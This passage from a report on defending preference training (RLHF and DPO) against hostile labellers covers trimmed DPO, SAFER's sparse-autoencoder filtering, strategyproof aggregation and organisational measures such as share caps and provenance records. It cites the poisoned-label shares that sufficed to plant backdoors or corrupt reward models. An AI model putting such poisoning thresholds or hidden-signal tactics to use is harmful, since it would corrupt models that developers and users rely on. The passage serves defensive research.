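Here v is the difference between the numerical descriptions of the two responses, and β is the DPO setting introduced earlier. The score s is the same whichever response won, so the developer can calculate it without knowing which labels are false. The developer then estimates K, the largest number of labels an attacker could flip, and removes the K pairs with the highest scores. A gentler version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

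Trimming works best when the attacker has flipped high-scoring pairs. An attacker who expects the defence can flip other pairs instead, but each of those flips has less effect. The developer also has to guess K. Even when nobody attacks, trimming removes the pairs whose responses differ most, and these may contain information that the remaining pairs lack.

The paper's explicit worst-case limit for trimmed DPO is never lower than the limit for ordinary DPO. For ordinary DPO, K flips can shift the average training signal by at most the sum of the K highest scores divided by the number of pairs. The limit for the trimmed version adds two further terms to this. Trimming therefore helps only if the model would learn much the same from the removed pairs as from the rest, which the developer has to check on its own data. The researchers tested the methods on three preference datasets, but their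 theory and most of their experiments concern the simplified form of DPO. The other kinds of model they tried were all small.

*CompassDPO* instead weakens training updates that conflict with the model's current preferences and limits the influence of the most extreme examples. The researchers tested it against the random flips described earlier, not against deliberately chosen ones. Weakening conflicting updates may also slow the model's learning when the model is wrong and the label is right.

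Some researchers remove suspect pairs by looking inside a reward model. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs concerning safety. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into more interpretable features, to identify 32 features related to safety. They then scored each pair by how strongly those features favoured the winning response, discarded the lowest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models.

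The new models did better on a standard safety test, although the originals already scored 92% and 95%. The low-scoring pairs may have been honest mistakes or unusual cases rather than sabotage. The features came from a reward model trained on the suspect labels, so an attacker who had corrupted that model might also have changed the scores.

### Removing the gain from exaggeration

The labeller who exaggerates calls for a different defence, because she would answer honestly if exaggerating gained her nothing. In the earlier example, she raised the average by giving a 10 when she believed the right score was 6. Suppose the developer instead takes the median, the middle score, and her nine colleagues give 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The median is 4 whether she gives 6 or 10.

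A rule is strategyproof if no labeller can ever get an outcome they like better by misreporting. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that existing methods for combining different people's preferences are not. One of their examples has two labellers, who can be thought of as caring about detail and about caution:

| Response | Detail | Caution |
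|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0.75 | 0 |

The first labeller values only detail and the second only caution. X gives each of them a benefit of 0.5, while Y gives the first 0.75 and the second nothing. If both are honest, the developer chooses X because its total is higher, at 1.0 compared with 0.75. Now suppose the first labeller pretends to dislike caution as strongly as she likes detail. X then appears to give her nothing, so its apparent total falls to 0.5 and the developer chooses Y. This raises her actual benefit to 0.75 and leaves her colleague with none. The researchers prove that, in the worst case, one such labeller can make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

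Full protection can also greatly reduce the total benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k labellers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total. The proof uses the classic voting theorem that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. With ten labellers, a rule that always followed one of them could leave the other nine with almost no benefit.

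They therefore propose a compromise. The developer fits a separate reward model to each labeller's answers and takes the median across labellers for each feature, such as detail or caution. It then allows for uncertainty in the estimates by choosing the model that does best under the least favourable plausible values. With d features and n labels per person, the two main limits shrink at these rates:

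$$\text{gain from misreporting} \sim \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{loss to the group} \sim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Collecting 100 times as many labels from each person reduces the upper bound on the gain from misreporting by a factor of ten. Increasing the number of labellers from ten to 40 halves the first part of the group's loss, but each person then has to provide 16 times as many labels to keep the second part from growing.

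These results assume that everybody's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, and that the developer can adjust the features independently. The proof would not apply if, for example, more detail always meant less caution. Each labeller's data must also cover the full range of ways the model might behave. The method has theoretical guarantees but has not been tested in experiments, and the setting it assumes seems very different from a project in which each labeller judges a small part of a varied dataset.

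The median has other weaknesses. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) studies labellers who each want the system to adopt their own answer. If the system takes the median on every prompt, they all move towards a common answer, because an honest labeller's unusual answer would never be chosen. Taking the median also discards knowledge held by a minority. If eight people rate the danger of a response at 1 and two toxicologists rate it at 9, the median is 1.

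For most preference labelling, these drawbacks probably outweigh the benefits of strategyproof rules. A labeller who supplies 0.1% of the labels gains little by exaggerating. Exaggeration is a more serious problem when a small panel of experts sets a policy or writes a rubric, but in that case the developer can ask the experts for reasons as well as scores.

### Organisational measures

A developer can also limit hostile labellers through the way it organises the work. Most of these measures have little direct evidence behind them:

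| Measure | Attack it should hinder | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Groups that gather on chosen items | Assumed or supported by proofs, with no trial against real attackers |
| Separate prompt writers and judges | Hidden signals in prompts | Untested; follows from how the backdoor attack works |
| Cap on each person's share | A lone saboteur | Untested; proofs show that damage grows with the number of hostile accounts |
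| Identity checks | One person with many accounts | No controlled test |
| Provenance records | Changes by insiders or intruders | Untested as a defence against poisoning |
| Removal of suspect data | Sabotage found after the event | Improved crowd datasets and a reward model, but not in a known attack |

A cap limits how many labels the developer accepts from one person. If nobody may supply more than 1% of the data, a group needs at least five accounts to reach 5%, roughly the share that was enough to plant a backdoor through full RLHF. But one account could still reach the 0.5% that was enough to corrupt just the reward model. A cap of 0.1% would raise that to five accounts but would also require at least 1,000 labellers. The developer would have to train more people and would get less work from its best ones.

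The cap on each labeller's share should apply to each kind of item as well as to the whole dataset. Someone who supplies 0.1% of all labels may have labelled most of the items about nerve agents or in Finnish. Capping each kind doesn't help with a secret signal, because the developer doesn't know that the items containing it form a separate kind.

Caps don't work if one person can open ten accounts, so they depend on identity checks. A vendor can check documents when it hires someone and occasionally confirm who is working. Former contractors have said that banned workers returned to Scale AI's programme, which suggests that occasional location checks are not enough. Identity checks also create a store of sensitive documents that can be exposed in a breach, as happened at Mercor. Nor do these checks stop a saboteur who works under his own name.

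A provenance record shows where each label came from. It should include a code for the labeller, the vendor, the prompt's author, the time, the version of the instructions and every later change. The developer can receive a copy of each label, or a digital fingerprint of it, as soon as the labeller submits it. If somebody at the vendor alters the label after review, the delivered version won't match that copy or fingerprint. The developer has to store the copy or fingerprint outside the vendor's systems, since an intruder who could change the labels might otherwise change the record too. A provenance record doesn't show whether the original label was honest.

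The records are most useful when the developer suspects a labeller. The developer can find all of that person's labels, along with those from accounts that shared a device with them or regularly gave the same unusual answers. It can then train one reward model with these labels and one without, and compare the two on the kinds of item the suspect labelled. An ordinary accuracy test could miss the difference, as it did in the backdoor experiment.

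Deleting hostile labels doesn't repair a model that has already learned from them. The developer has to retrain the reward model, and also the main model if the reward model's scores shaped it. That can be expensive, so developers have a reason to check doubtful labels before training starts. Like tests for whether labellers are using chatbots, these checks will flag some honest people, and removing their labels may remove most of the evidence for an unpopular view.
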